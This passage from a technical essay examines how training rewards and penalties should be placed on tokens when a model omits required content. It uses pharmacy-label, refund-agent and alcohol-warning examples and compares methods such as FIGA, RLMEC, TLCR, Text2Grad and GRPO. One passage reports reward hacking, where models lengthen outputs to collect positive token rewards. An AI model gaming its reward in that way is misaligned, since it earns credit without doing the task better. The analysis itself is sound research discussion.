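In example C, suppose an answer scores 1 if it contains the alcohol warning anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. Until the model ends the answer, it can still add the warning, so the highest score it can still get is 1. The end token lowers that to 0 and so receives the whole penalty. If the answer has a maximum length, the penalty may fall slightly earlier, on the first token that leaves too little room for the warning.

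In example B, the agent scores 1 only if it verifies the customer's identity before it issues the refund. It loses nothing by reading the message and looking up the order, since it can still verify the customer afterwards. It loses the full point when it issues the refund without verifying the customer. It loses nothing more by confirming the payment, because the point is already gone. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains, however, that some methods for labelling the steps of a solution find the first wrong step and label every later step as incorrect too. In example B, these methods would label both the refund and the confirmation as incorrect.

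A stricter rule for example A would also put the charge in one place. If the pharmacy rejects any label that doesn't mention food before the frequency, nothing the model writes after "daily" can fix the label, so "daily" gets the whole charge.

The right placement therefore depends on whether the content can still be supplied later, and a single corrected text doesn't contain this information. Suppose the supervisor in example B inserts the verification before the agent looks up the order. Edit distance would then mark the lookup as an error, although the policy allows either order. One remedy is to compare the output with every acceptable version and use the closest. The lookup is then not marked, because one acceptable version has the verification after it. In example C, one acceptable version repeats the whole original answer and adds the warning at the end, so only the end token is marked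 as an error. But someone has to list the acceptable versions or write a rule that covers them.

Even in example A, edit distance can be misleading about word order. "Take two tablets daily with food" contains every required word, but its distance from the reference is 2, the same as for the label without "with food". The penalty on "daily" is a mistake unless the pharmacy's fixed order matters.

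### Ideal and actual continuations

The best attainable score, B(s), assumes an ideal continuation, but a model that could still add the warning in example C may be very unlikely to do so. The alternative is to replace B(s) with V, the average score of the model's own continuations, as used in the definition of advantage.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates this value directly by having the model complete an unfinished answer several times and averaging the scores. The change in this average from one point to the next is the estimated advantage of the text in between. In its experiments on mathematics problems, most steps hardly changed the model's chance of success.

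Suppose the model in example C, when it includes the warning, usually puts it right after the dose. The table gives invented values for an answer that never includes the warning. The last column is the chance that at least one of eight continuations would contain it.

| Written so far | Best attainable score | Average over the model's own continuations | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
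| Nothing | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Dose | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Dose and times | 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Dose, times and length of course | 1 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Finished answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ideal continuations, the end token carries the full charge of 1. With the model's own continuations, the sentence about times carries 0.20, because the model has passed the place where it normally puts the warning. The sentence about the length of the course and the end token carry 0.05 each. These charges add up to only 0.30 because the model already had a 70% chance of leaving out the warning before it wrote anything. If the model never includes the warning, the average is zero throughout, so no token carries any charge.

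With a pass-or-fail score, using the model's own continuations instead of ideal ones can move the charge earlier but not later, because once the best continuation fails, the model's own must fail too. With partial credit, the charge can also move later. Suppose the agent in example B gets half a point for verifying the customer after the refund, when the company may still be able to recall the money. With ideal continuations, the refund carries a charge of 0.5, because the best possible score falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the agent never verifies first and does so afterwards 40% of the time, its average score is 0.2 both before and after the refund. Its own continuations therefore put no charge on the refund, and the 0.2 is lost when the agent finishes without verifying the customer.

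The continuations can also come from a different model. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call this model the prover and reward each step by the change in the prover's chance of success. They found that a very capable prover is a poor choice, because it can recover from almost any step and so gives nearly all of them a score of zero. Using the best attainable score is like using a prover whose continuations are always ideal, and in example C it gives every token before the end a charge of zero. In examples A and B, however, even an ideal continuation can't remove "daily" or undo the refund, so the charge still identifies a particular step.

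One of the provers that Setlur and colleagues studied draws K continuations from the model and keeps the best. If one continuation succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The last column of the table shows this probability for K = 8. A larger K brings the prover closer to the ideal if p is above zero, but the researchers got better results with K somewhat above 1 than with very large values. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewards from well-chosen provers raised accuracy by more than 6% over rewards for the final answer alone. There are many ways to recover from a bad step in a mathematical solution, so the best prover for omissions could be quite different.

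All these estimates are noisy when they rest on a few continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to label a step, by the share of continuations that succeed or by whether at least one does. The "at least one" label approximates the best attainable score, but it often fails for content that the model rarely includes. At a success rate of 5%, all eight continuations miss the warning about 66% of the time, and the label would wrongly indicate that the answer could not be fixed. The share of successes is also unstable because, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out, repeating the same procedure can give a different count. Telling a 10% success rate from 5% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 200 continuations from each point.

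To limit computation, Kazemnejad and colleagues compute one advantage for each reasoning step and give it to every token in the step. This estimate can link the drop in example C to the sentence about times, but not to a particular word. *TPPO* (2026) measures values at a few points along a response and similarly cautions that the change between two points doesn't establish whether each token in between helped or hurt.

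Even a precise estimate from the model's own continuations does not measure the best attainable score. *SCAN* (2025) makes this point about mathematical reasoning, where labels from sampled continuations measure how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. In example C, the sentence about times is accurate and the user needs it, yet this method assigns it most of the blame. That blame is misplaced for deciding when the answer broke the rule, but it can still be useful for training because it falls where this model would normally have written the warning.

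## Rewarding the inserted words and leaving the original unpenalized

The penalties in the previous section apply to tokens that the model wrote. The usual way to learn from edits instead rewards the words that the editor added and gives the original text no score.

Four research projects from 2023 and 2024 developed versions of this approach. In each, a language model corrected weak answers with as few changes as possible, and the researchers compared each answer with its correction to find the changed tokens. All four methods reward inserted words, but two can also penalize the original in ways their labels don't show.

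### Two uses of the same labels

*TLCR* starts with pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. GPT-4 is given both and makes small changes to the worse one. The positive, negative and neutral labels described earlier come from the diff of this edit.

The researchers use these labels to train a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability D that a token is positive, given the prompt and the text before it. The target for D is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative tokens and 0.5 for neutral ones. During reinforcement learning, each token's reward is 2D − 1, so a token with D = 0.5 gets zero.

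In Example A, the discriminator learns from ten tokens, four in the original and six in the corrected label. "With" and "food" have a target of 1, and the other eight tokens have a target of 0.5. One of those eight is the "daily" directly after "Take two tablets", where the model left out "with food". The discriminator therefore learns to treat the omission as neutral.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, use no discriminator and train the model directly on the corrected text. Their method, FIGA, gives added and replacement tokens a weight of 1, deleted and substituted tokens a weight of 0.5, and unchanged tokens a weight of 0. Training minimizes this loss:

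L = −Σ log P(added or replacement token) + 0.5 × Σ log P(deleted or substituted token)

Each P is the model's probability for the token, given the prompt and the preceding text. For example A, the second sum is empty, which leaves

L = −log P("with" | "Take two tablets") − log P("food" | "Take two tablets with")

The only direct way to reduce this loss is to make the two inserted words more probable. The loss has no term for "daily", either after "tablets" or after "with food".

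FIGA therefore shows the model what to write, while TLCR can reward "with food" only if the model produces the phrase itself.

Reinforcement learning can still penalize the original slightly, because a token with zero reward has a negative advantage when the expected reward is positive. Suppose the discriminator gives "with" and "food" a reward of 1 each and every other token 0, and that after "Take two tablets" the model writes "with food" 5% of the time and "daily" otherwise. The expected reward at the gap is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so "with" has an advantage of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, and "daily", the next word in the original, has an advantage of −0.1. If the model never writes "with food", the expected reward is zero and so is the advantage of "daily".

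### Penalties that the labels do not show

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* introduces RLMEC, a method for mathematics and question answering. The researchers train a rewriting model to repair a faulty solution with few changes, given the question and a correct solution. They then use this model to give each token a reward of P − 0.5, where P is the probability that the rewriting model would write that token at that point. For a faulty solution, they limit the reward to between −0.1 and 0, so its tokens can lose credit but not gain any.

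According to the paper, wrong tokens receive low probabilities because the rewriting model would replace them. The paper doesn't discuss insertions, but the formula should treat them similarly. A rewriting model that can correct example A gives "with" a high probability after "Take two tablets". If it gives "daily" a probability of 0.1 there, the reward is −0.4 before the limit and −0.1 after it. RLMEC would then penalize "daily", although a diff labels it as unchanged.

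The penalty can also move to a later token when the missing text could go in several places. Suppose the rewriting model in example C is equally likely to put the alcohol warning at the start, after the dose or at the end. At the start, the answer's own first token has a probability of 2/3, which is above 0.5 and so brings no penalty. After the dose, two places remain, so the answer's own next token has a probability of 1/2, which also brings no penalty. At the end, only one place remains and the rewriting model will almost certainly add the warning there, so the end token has a probability near zero and gets the full −0.1 if the method scores it. The best attainable score also penalizes this token.

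RLMEC also credits the inserted words. In a second part of its training, the model learns to imitate the rewritten solution, with extra weight on the added and replaced tokens.

The hidden penalty in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* has a different cause. The researchers train a reward model that scores every token and averages the scores over the output. Training pushes the corrected text's average above the original's. If both texts have the same length and the unchanged tokens keep the same scores, those tokens cancel out and only the edited ones affect the comparison, but an insertion makes the lengths differ.

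In example A, each token's score has a weight of one quarter in the original's average and one sixth in the corrected label's. The table shows how much the difference between the two averages changes when one token's score rises by one.

| Token | Effect through the corrected label | Effect through the original | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take", "two" or "tablets" | +1/6 | −1/4 | −1/12 |
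| "with" or "food" | +1/6 | None | +1/6 |
| "daily" after "with food" | +1/6 | None | +1/6 |
| "daily" after "tablets" | None | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Training raises the scores with a positive total and lowers those with a negative one. It pushes hardest on "daily" directly after "tablets", lowering its score. "Daily" has two rows because the reward model's score for a word depends on the preceding text, so it can differ between the labels. The researchers want unchanged tokens to keep the same score, but the loss doesn't require it. Their reward model could therefore learn to penalize every original token after an omission for that omission.

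### What the experiments found

All four papers compare their method with PPO that uses one score for the whole output. The trained models had 7 or 13 billion parameters and are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Editor | Trained model | Result | PPO with one score per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLCR | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench | 4.68 |
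| FIGA | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca 7B | 34.9, averaged over seven measures | 33.1 |
| RLMEC | Claude 2, then a model trained on its edits | 13B models | 68.6% on question answering, 44.3% on mathematics | 64.6% and 40.9% |
| Averaged token scores | Claude 2 | LLaMA 7B | Preferred to an OpenAI reference model in 51.6% of comparisons | 46.5% |

The training data also differed. *TLCR* uses a public set of 112,000 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Guo and colleagues kept 17,333 cases in which the model's own answer scored badly and a reference answer scored well, and FIGA still beat PPO with about 85,000 examples. RLMEC led its closest competitor by 2.2 percentage points on question answering and 1.2 on mathematics, which was less than its lead over PPO.

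None of these benchmarks separates omissions from other errors. A method could improve its score by correcting false statements and still leave out as much as before.

The papers also differ on how much token scores contribute. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, PPO trained on the edited answers reached 51.2% with a single score per output. Token scores added only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error of 1.8, so the edited data account for nearly all of the improvement. But in *TLCR*, PPO with a single score did worse on GPT-4's edited answers (4.21) than on the ordinary pairs (4.68), and the edited data helped only with token rewards. The two projects used different editors, data and judges, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

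Without any penalty on the original, FIGA's average score fell from 34.9 to 34.2. Almost all of this drop came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where the score fell from 42.0 to 37.0. The penalties therefore seem to have helped mainly with false content.

Penalties also did harm when the researchers applied them broadly. FIGA normally penalizes a deleted or substituted token only if the model had given it a probability above about 55%. When the researchers penalized every deleted or substituted token, whatever its probability, the average fell to 28.1, compared with 31.7 before training. This result supports caution about penalizing a correct word such as "daily", since penalizing even words that the editor had removed could damage the model.

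RLMEC gives similar evidence that it helps to show the model what to write. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its 13B model solved 58.2% with the full method and 58.6% with imitation of the rewritten solutions alone. With the token rewards but no imitation, it solved 7.4%, down from 56.6% before training. The researchers suggest that a model guided only by token rewards has too many possible solutions to search through. On a question-answering test, however, adding the token rewards to imitation raised accuracy from 77.9% to 79.5%.

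Only one of these papers reports a count of omissions. Guo and colleagues had three people examine answers to 20 instructions before and after training. The share of answers that lacked detail fell from 35% to 10%, or by about five answers. For this fault, the editor had a separate prompt with instructions to take the missing details from a reference answer. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the sample was tiny and the researchers didn't compare their method with ordinary training on the corrected answers.

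FIGA also did less well when other researchers tested it. In the *TLCR* experiments, it scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, below PPO. In the RLMEC experiments, it lowered a 7B model's question-answering accuracy from 58.9% to 54.9%.

### A clean record for an incomplete output

A developer could also use a token-level reward model to check new outputs. But because the model scores omissions as neutral, it would not penalize an incomplete output if every token in it is acceptable.

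Suppose a reward model gives −1 to a wrong number, +1 each to "with" and "food", and 0 to everything else. The scores for four labels would be:

| Label | Lowest token score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Take two tablets with food daily | 0 | 2 |
| Take two tablets daily | 0 | 0 |
| Take three tablets with food daily | −1 | 1 |
| Take three tablets daily | −1 | −1 |

If the developer flags any label that contains a negative token, the incomplete label passes. Its total is lower than the complete label's, but also lower than that of a label with the wrong dose, because the total depends on how many words the missing content has. Omitting a ten-word warning would lower the total by ten points, however serious or trivial the warning was.

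The developer could set a minimum total instead, but the right minimum depends on which medicines need the instruction about food, so this check still requires a reference.

### When a critique says that something is missing

A written critique can identify missing content without any edit. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns critiques into token rewards. GPT-4o first critiques an output and lists the output's good and poor phrases. Tokens in good phrases get +1, tokens in poor phrases get −1, and all others get 0. A smaller model learns to do the same, and its lists supply the rewards for PPO.

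The listed phrases must be exact quotations from the output, and the researchers remove any that don't match. This rule ensures that rewards apply only to text in the output, but it means missing information can't be listed. In the prompt for summaries, the researchers ask GPT-4o to consider what important information is missing, but it can give its answer only in the critique.

In one of the paper's examples, the critique faults a summary of a post about an unpublished novel for omitting a worry that the manuscript may be rejected. The poor phrases are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", though the critique doesn't call either one wrong. The prompt's definition of a poor phrase includes one that is less important and could make room for more critical content, so the method in effect penalizes words for taking up space that the missing content needed.

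That is a reasonable rule for a short summary, where including one detail can mean dropping another. It doesn't suit example A, because every word in "Take two tablets daily" is necessary. GPT-4o could either list no poor phrases, so that the omission has no effect, or list a correct word. Either way, the model in training receives only the token rewards, not the critique, so the words "with food" are lost even if the critique contains them.

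Penalizing a nearby phrase can still work when the model can already supply what is missing. In one of the paper's programming examples, the code has to check two strings joined in either order, but it never joins them. The reward model marks an existing loop as faulty, and Wang and colleagues report that the trained model replaced the loop with code that passed all the tests. The penalty contained no information about joining the strings, so the model must already have been able to write that check.

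The researchers used SLF5K, a collection of 5,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries and feedback, to compare several ways of placing rewards. They measured ROUGE-L, which scores a summary higher when it shares more words, in the same order, with the human-written one.

| Source and placement of rewards | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o critiques, equal reward for every token in a listed phrase | 0.291 |
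| Human feedback, equal reward for every token in a listed phrase | 0.286 |
| Phrases chosen by GPT-4o without reasoning first | 0.275 |
| One score for the whole output (PPO) | 0.262 |
| Larger reward for the first tokens of each phrase | 0.253 |
| Larger reward for nouns and verbs in each phrase | 0.237 |
| Labels on about 70% of all tokens | 0.196 |

More detailed credit was not always better. Labeling most of the tokens gave the worst result, which the researchers attribute to noise from verbs and function words. The phrases in the full method covered only about 30% of the tokens. However, every placement in the comparison scores only words that are present, so the results can't show where the credit for an omission should go.

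Another of the paper's measures, BERTScore, comes closer to measuring completeness. It compares words by meaning. Its precision reflects how much of the output matches the human summary, and its recall reflects how much of the human summary the output covers. Compared with the model before training, Text2Grad raised precision from 0.848 to 0.903 but recall only from 0.894 to 0.902. The method seems to have removed unneeded content more than it restored missing content. This inference is indirect and BERTScore has a narrow range, but the result is what one would expect from rewards that fall only on existing words.

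The smaller reward model also missed many faults in words that were present. It found 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor in the summaries and 22% in general question answering. The researchers argue that missing a bad token does less harm than penalizing a good one, because a missed token adds nothing to the update. That is a sensible priority for training, but it makes the absence of penalized tokens even weaker evidence that an output is good.

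### Rewards for extra text

If inserted words earn credit and nothing is penalized, a model can raise its reward by writing more. *TLCR* tested this by removing all negative rewards, and the outputs grew longer as the model produced more tokens with positive rewards. When the researchers removed the positive rewards instead, the outputs became shorter. In both cases the model drifted far from its starting point, and the paper calls this behaviour reward hacking, earning reward without doing the task better.

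A training set of corrections that only insert text would unintentionally create the first of these conditions. The discriminator's targets would all be 0.5 or 1, so it would never learn to give a negative reward. In one of the paper's examples, an answer lists the first ten prime numbers and then repeats the list three times. The discriminator marks the repetitions as negative, but it could learn this only because its training data included deletions and substitutions.

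Averaging the token scores gives some protection against padding, since extra text raises the average only if it scores higher than the rest. But *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* uses averages only to train the reward model. In reinforcement learning, each token receives its own score, and the scores add up over the output.

Another problem with this change is that the training comparison doesn't determine which score counts as zero. If every token's score rises by the same amount, both averages rise equally and the difference between them stays the same. If ordinary tokens happen to score above zero, each one adds to the total and longer outputs earn more, while if they score below zero, shorter outputs do. The paper doesn't report output lengths, so it is unclear whether this happened.

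The editor's choices also matter. For the same paper, Claude 2 received only the weaker answer, without a reference answer, and a request to make it more helpful with minimal changes. One of the originals was already an acceptable explanation of how machine learning works, but Claude 2 inserted phrases such as "over time" and added a closing sentence that partly repeats the first two. Training on this correction treats the additions as repairs, even though the original had no obvious omission.

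The other three projects gave the editor a preferred or correct answer to work from, which ties the insertions to a reference. Even then, a correction doesn't show when to leave content out. FIGA gives unchanged tokens a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from a label that the pharmacist approves. Suppose half the medicines must be taken with food. The corrections train the model to add "with food" to those labels, but nothing trains it to leave the phrase off the others. If it starts adding the phrase to every label, only new corrections that delete it can stop this.

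Giving unchanged tokens some weight might help, because the approved labels would then count as examples to imitate. When Guo and colleagues tried a weight of 0.3, the average score fell from 34.9 to 33.0, but they applied the weight to the unchanged parts of corrected answers and didn't test the effect of adding approved answers.

### What the inserted words teach

Rewarding the inserted words has a clear advantage when the missing content could go in several places. If an editor puts the alcohol warning after the dose in example C, rewarding it there teaches the model one good position without marking the others as wrong. In example B, rewarding the inserted identity check teaches the model one acceptable place for it without penalizing the order lookup.

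A common objection to imitation is that a model trained on someone else's complete answer learns to continue that person's sentences, but has to continue its own when it writes alone. Insertion-only corrections largely avoid this problem at the first gap. In example A, the model wrote "Take two tablets" itself, so the credit for "with" applies to a situation the model encounters when it writes alone. Only "food" follows a word that the editor supplied.

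FIGA's results suggest that staying close to the model's own text helps. The edited answers differed from the originals by an average of 39 edit operations, compared with 76 for the reference answers. When Guo and colleagues trained on the reference answers instead, the average score dropped from 34.9 to 31.1.

A long insertion weakens this advantage, because most of its words follow other inserted words. FIGA also spreads credit poorly across a long insertion. It gives all four words of "Do not drink alcohol" the same weight, although the choice that matters most is to begin the warning, and "alcohol" is easy to predict after "Do not drink". Reinforcement learning can handle this better, because the advantage of the first word includes the expected rewards of later words, as in the calculation for "with" above, but only if the model sometimes writes the warning during training.

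Imitation is therefore the more dependable of the two for content that the model rarely writes. It credits the inserted words whether or not the model would have generated them, and the push on an inserted word is strongest when the model assigns it a low probability.

The effect on the original is less direct. When training makes "with" more probable after "Take two tablets", the other tokens together lose the same amount of probability. "Daily" normally loses some, but so do "every" and "each", and FIGA's loss does not identify "daily" as the word the model wrote when it left out the instruction about food.

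## Penalizing the token next to the gap

A training method can instead give a negative score to the token after the gap, which is "daily" in example A. Annotators who apply the right-hand rule already mark that token.

The argument for penalizing "daily" is that the model wrote it where "with food" should have begun, so it is the nearest thing to a wrong decision in the label. The penalty also doesn't require knowing the missing words. It needs only a tag that marks the gap's position, whereas a method that rewards inserted words can't work from such a tag.

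The argument against penalizing "daily" is that the word is correct and the pharmacist objects only that it came too early. The corrected label keeps it, right after "with food". Ideally, training would make "daily" less probable after "Take two tablets" without changing its probability after "Take two tablets with food". The penalty also doesn't show the model what to write instead.

### Where the probability goes

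A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u

If a is the token the model wrote, the derivative of log p(a) is 1 − p(a) with respect to the logit of a and −p(v) with respect to the logit of any other token v. A penalty moves the logits in the opposite direction, so with step size η, the logit of a falls by η(1 − p(a)) and the logit of each other token v rises by η × p(v). The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest increase, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also proves this result.

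The table applies this to example A with invented probabilities for the token after "Take two tablets". The calculation treats "other" as a single token and changes the logits directly, with η = 1. Real training changes the model's parameters, which affect the logits in many contexts at once.

| Update | daily | each | with | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| One step against "daily" | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
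| Four steps against "daily" | 0.024 | 0.854 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| One step in favour of "with" | 0.403 | 0.238 | 0.301 | 0.058 |
| One step against "daily" and one in favour of "with" | 0.279 | 0.315 | 0.343 | 0.063 |

One step penalizing "daily" lowers its probability by 0.146. About 77% of that probability goes to "each", which leads to a label such as "Take two tablets each morning" that still doesn't mention food. Only 17% goes to "with". A step in favour of "with" triples its probability and lowers the probability of "daily" more than the penalty does.

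Repeating the penalty raises the probability of "with" to 0.143 after two steps but lowers it to 0.088 after four, below its starting value, because "each" has become dominant. This result assumes that training keeps penalizing the same stored label. A model that writes new labels during training would soon produce "each" and be penalized for that too.

### Likely and unlikely tokens

The effect on "with" depends on how probable "daily" was. Let C be the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. A small step against token a raises the probability of another token v only if

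p(v) + p(a) > C

In example A, the probabilities of "with" and "daily" add up to 0.70, which is more than C (0.435), so "with" gains at first. If "each" instead had a probability of 0.80 and "daily" only 0.05, "with" and "daily" would add up to 0.15, which is less than C (now 0.655), and one full step against "daily" would lower "with" from 0.100 to 0.056.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same comparison with C in a proof. C can never exceed the highest probability, so a small step against the most probable token raises every alternative. In the paper's training experiments, penalizing the most probable tokens generally spread the distribution out, while penalizing unlikely tokens concentrated it.

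Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the concentration a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs per run that people or other models had written in advance. Both the preferred and rejected answers became less probable during training.

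To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, so raising their probability can reinforce whatever the model already tended to write.

Ren and Sutherland reduced the effect by first training the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began penalizing them. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%.

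The effect of penalizing "daily" depends on where the incomplete label came from. If the model in training has just written it, "daily" is usually a fairly probable word. If an older model or a human wrote it, "daily" may be improbable for the model in training, and penalizing it could make the missing phrase less likely.

### Correct words inside wrong answers

Group-based reinforcement learning routinely penalizes correct words, because GRPO gives every token in a poor output the same negative advantage. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the good outputs. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. For each problem, they made a single GRPO update and measured how much more probable the correct answers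 had become.

Some correct answers became only slightly more probable, and some became less probable. For many of these problems, the gains were several times larger when the researchers removed the penalties on incorrect answers. The smallest gains occurred when an incorrect answer was almost right.

One of their examples is an omission. The problem asks how many odd primes are less than 30. An incorrect answer lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of the final set, so it counts eight instead of nine. The penalized tokens that most held back the correct answers included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

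Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on such tokens. On five mathematics tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 41.9% with the selective penalty. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 33.9% to 36.3%. The differences are small, and one of the tests has only 30 problems. But removing all penalties lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average to 39.8%, so the penalties helped overall, even though some did harm.

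Penalizing only the token after the gap avoids much of this harm because it leaves "Take", "two" and "tablets" alone, but the word it penalizes still belongs in the corrected label.

### Spill-over to other contexts

A model uses the same parameters in every context, so a penalty on "daily" in one place can lower it elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, analyse this for GRPO. They approximate the influence of one token's update on another as the product of two factors. One is the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two contexts. The other depends on the predicted probabilities, and if both tokens are the same word, it is approximately

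(1 − p)(1 − p′)

where p and p′ are the word's probabilities in the two contexts. Spill-over is thus strongest between uses of the same word that the model wasn't sure of. For different words, this factor is usually close to zero.

The researchers tested this by removing selected tokens from an update and checking how the result changed. Uncertain occurrences of the same word had raised the studied word's probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for random tokens. For nearly half of all tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the token's own advantage.

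In example A, p is 0.60. If the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.90 after "Take two tablets with food", the factor is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If that probability is 0.50, the factor is 0.20. By the same approximation, the benefit to "with" at the gap is 0.70 − 0.435 = 0.265, the margin by which it passes the test in the previous subsection. The penalty therefore makes the corrected label more probable overall, even if the model represents the two contexts identically. If "daily" had been unlikely at the gap, both effects would have made the corrected label less probable.

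The spill-over to other medicines may matter more. "Take two tablets daily" is a complete label for a medicine that patients can take on an empty stomach. Only the prompt differs, so the model's internal representations may be very similar. If "daily" also has a probability of 0.60 there, the factor is 0.16, and the penalty will lower the probability of a word that is correct in that label.

Positive examples can offset these losses. Cheng and colleagues propose that words common to good and bad outputs receive opposing updates that largely cancel, while words specific to good outputs keep their credit. In a group with both good and bad outputs, the updates to "Take two tablets" would mostly cancel, and "with food" would gain credit. *TTPO* (2026) similarly attributes GRPO's tolerance of misplaced penalties to the positive updates from good outputs.

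A method that adds a gap penalty to the usual edit scores would lack part of this protection. "Daily" would score −1 in the original label but 0 in the corrected one, because the editor didn't change it. Giving "daily" a positive score in the corrected label would offset the penalty. Approved labels for other medicines could also offset the penalty on "daily" right after "tablets".

*TTPO* applies GRPO only to outputs it treats as wrong, so it gets no positive updates from GRPO. It penalizes only tokens to which the model gave low probability, on the theory that likely tokens are usually correct. This is sensible for a strange word or a miscalculation, but the filter would probably not penalize "daily". When a model habitually leaves something out, the words it writes instead are likely ones, so the filter would leave that habit unpenalized.

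### The preceding token and wider windows

Penalizing "tablets", the token before the gap, is worse than penalizing "daily", the token after it. In an insertion-only correction, everything before the first gap stays the same, so "tablets" follows "Take two" in both labels. The probability of "tablets" in that context is a factor in the probability of the corrected label, and penalizing the word directly lowers it. Penalizing the original "daily" doesn't directly lower any factor, because it follows "Take two tablets", where the corrected label has "with".

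Spreading the penalty over several tokens can help when the position of the gap is uncertain, as in example C, but most of the penalty then falls on tokens that didn't cause the omission. If the label had been "Take two tablets daily for ten days", "for" would be a sensible continuation of "daily", and penalizing it might only teach the model to end the instruction early. Assigning the penalty by edit distance has the same drawback, since it also penalizes "for".

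The form of the penalty affects which word in a window is pushed down most. Suppose the window is "tablets daily", with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60. One common penalty, the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p), grows with the probability p of the penalized text. Applied to each word separately, it pushes the word's own logit down in proportion to p, so the push is 0.95 on "tablets" and 0.60 on "daily".

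A single loss on the whole window uses the joint probability P = 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The push on each word's logit is (1 − p) × P/(1 − P), where p is that word's own probability. This gives 0.07 for "tablets" and 0.53 for "daily", so the loss acts mostly on the less probable word.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi et al., 2024) uses this version to train translation models on errors marked by professional translators. In one example, the model wrote "disguise" instead of "adversity". Its vocabulary splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". "Guise" is a reasonable continuation of "dis", so training should mainly discourage "dis".

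### Translation systems trained on error spans

Zhang and colleagues call their method Training with Annotations. It penalizes any token with at least one character inside an error span as part of that span, with a weight of 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. The model learns to imitate the tokens before the first error, and the loss excludes correct tokens after it.

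The paper doesn't give a separate rule for omissions. If an annotator records the omission in example A only in the source text or with a separate tag, the English label contains no error span. The method then treats the label as error-free and trains the model to imitate it, which makes "daily" more probable after "Take two tablets". If the annotator instead marks "daily" as a major error, the word contributes a loss of −5 × log(1 − 0.60), or about 4.6.

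The researchers trained models with 602 million parameters on about 28,000 English-to-German and 31,000 Chinese-to-English translations. The table shows how each part of the method changed scores on MetricX, an automatic measure where lower is better.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| Imitating whole translations | 3.573 | 4.253 |
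| Imitating only tokens outside error spans | 3.488 | 4.120 |
| Also penalizing error spans | 3.325 | 4.088 |
| Also ignoring correct tokens after the first error | 2.944 | 4.091 |

The penalties clearly improved results for German, but the change for Chinese was not statistically significant. Ignoring the tokens after the first error brought the largest single gain for German after the initial imitation and none for Chinese. That result gives some support for leaving the words after "daily" unscored when the error is an omission, though the researchers had previously been rewarding such tokens, not penalizing them.

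The form of the penalty made a large difference. Lowering the log-probability of each error span directly, as in the worked example for "daily", gave a German score of 3.477 instead of 2.944 and a Chinese score of 4.730 instead of 4.091. For a single token, the unlikelihood loss multiplies this penalty by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when the token's probability p is 0.60 but only 0.05 when p is 0.05. The unlikelihood penalty therefore fades as the token becomes unlikely, whereas a constant penalty would then push probability away from most alternatives. This may explain part of the difference.

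In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning instead. A program called xCOMET finds error spans in each new translation and grades their severity, and every word in a span gets the same reward. The best of the five reward scales they tried had no negative numbers. It gave 8 for a correct word, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major error, and 1 for a critical error. A reward of 2 can still discourage a word if the usual reward at that point is 8.

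With these rewards, English-to-French translations scored 87.2 on COMET22, an automatic quality measure, compared with 86.0 after ordinary supervised training. A scale of 0, −1, −5 and −25 also gave 86.0. In human ratings of 200 shorter English-to-German texts, token-level rewards did about as well as one reward per translation. On a newer test set with longer texts, they scored 2.3 points higher out of 100.

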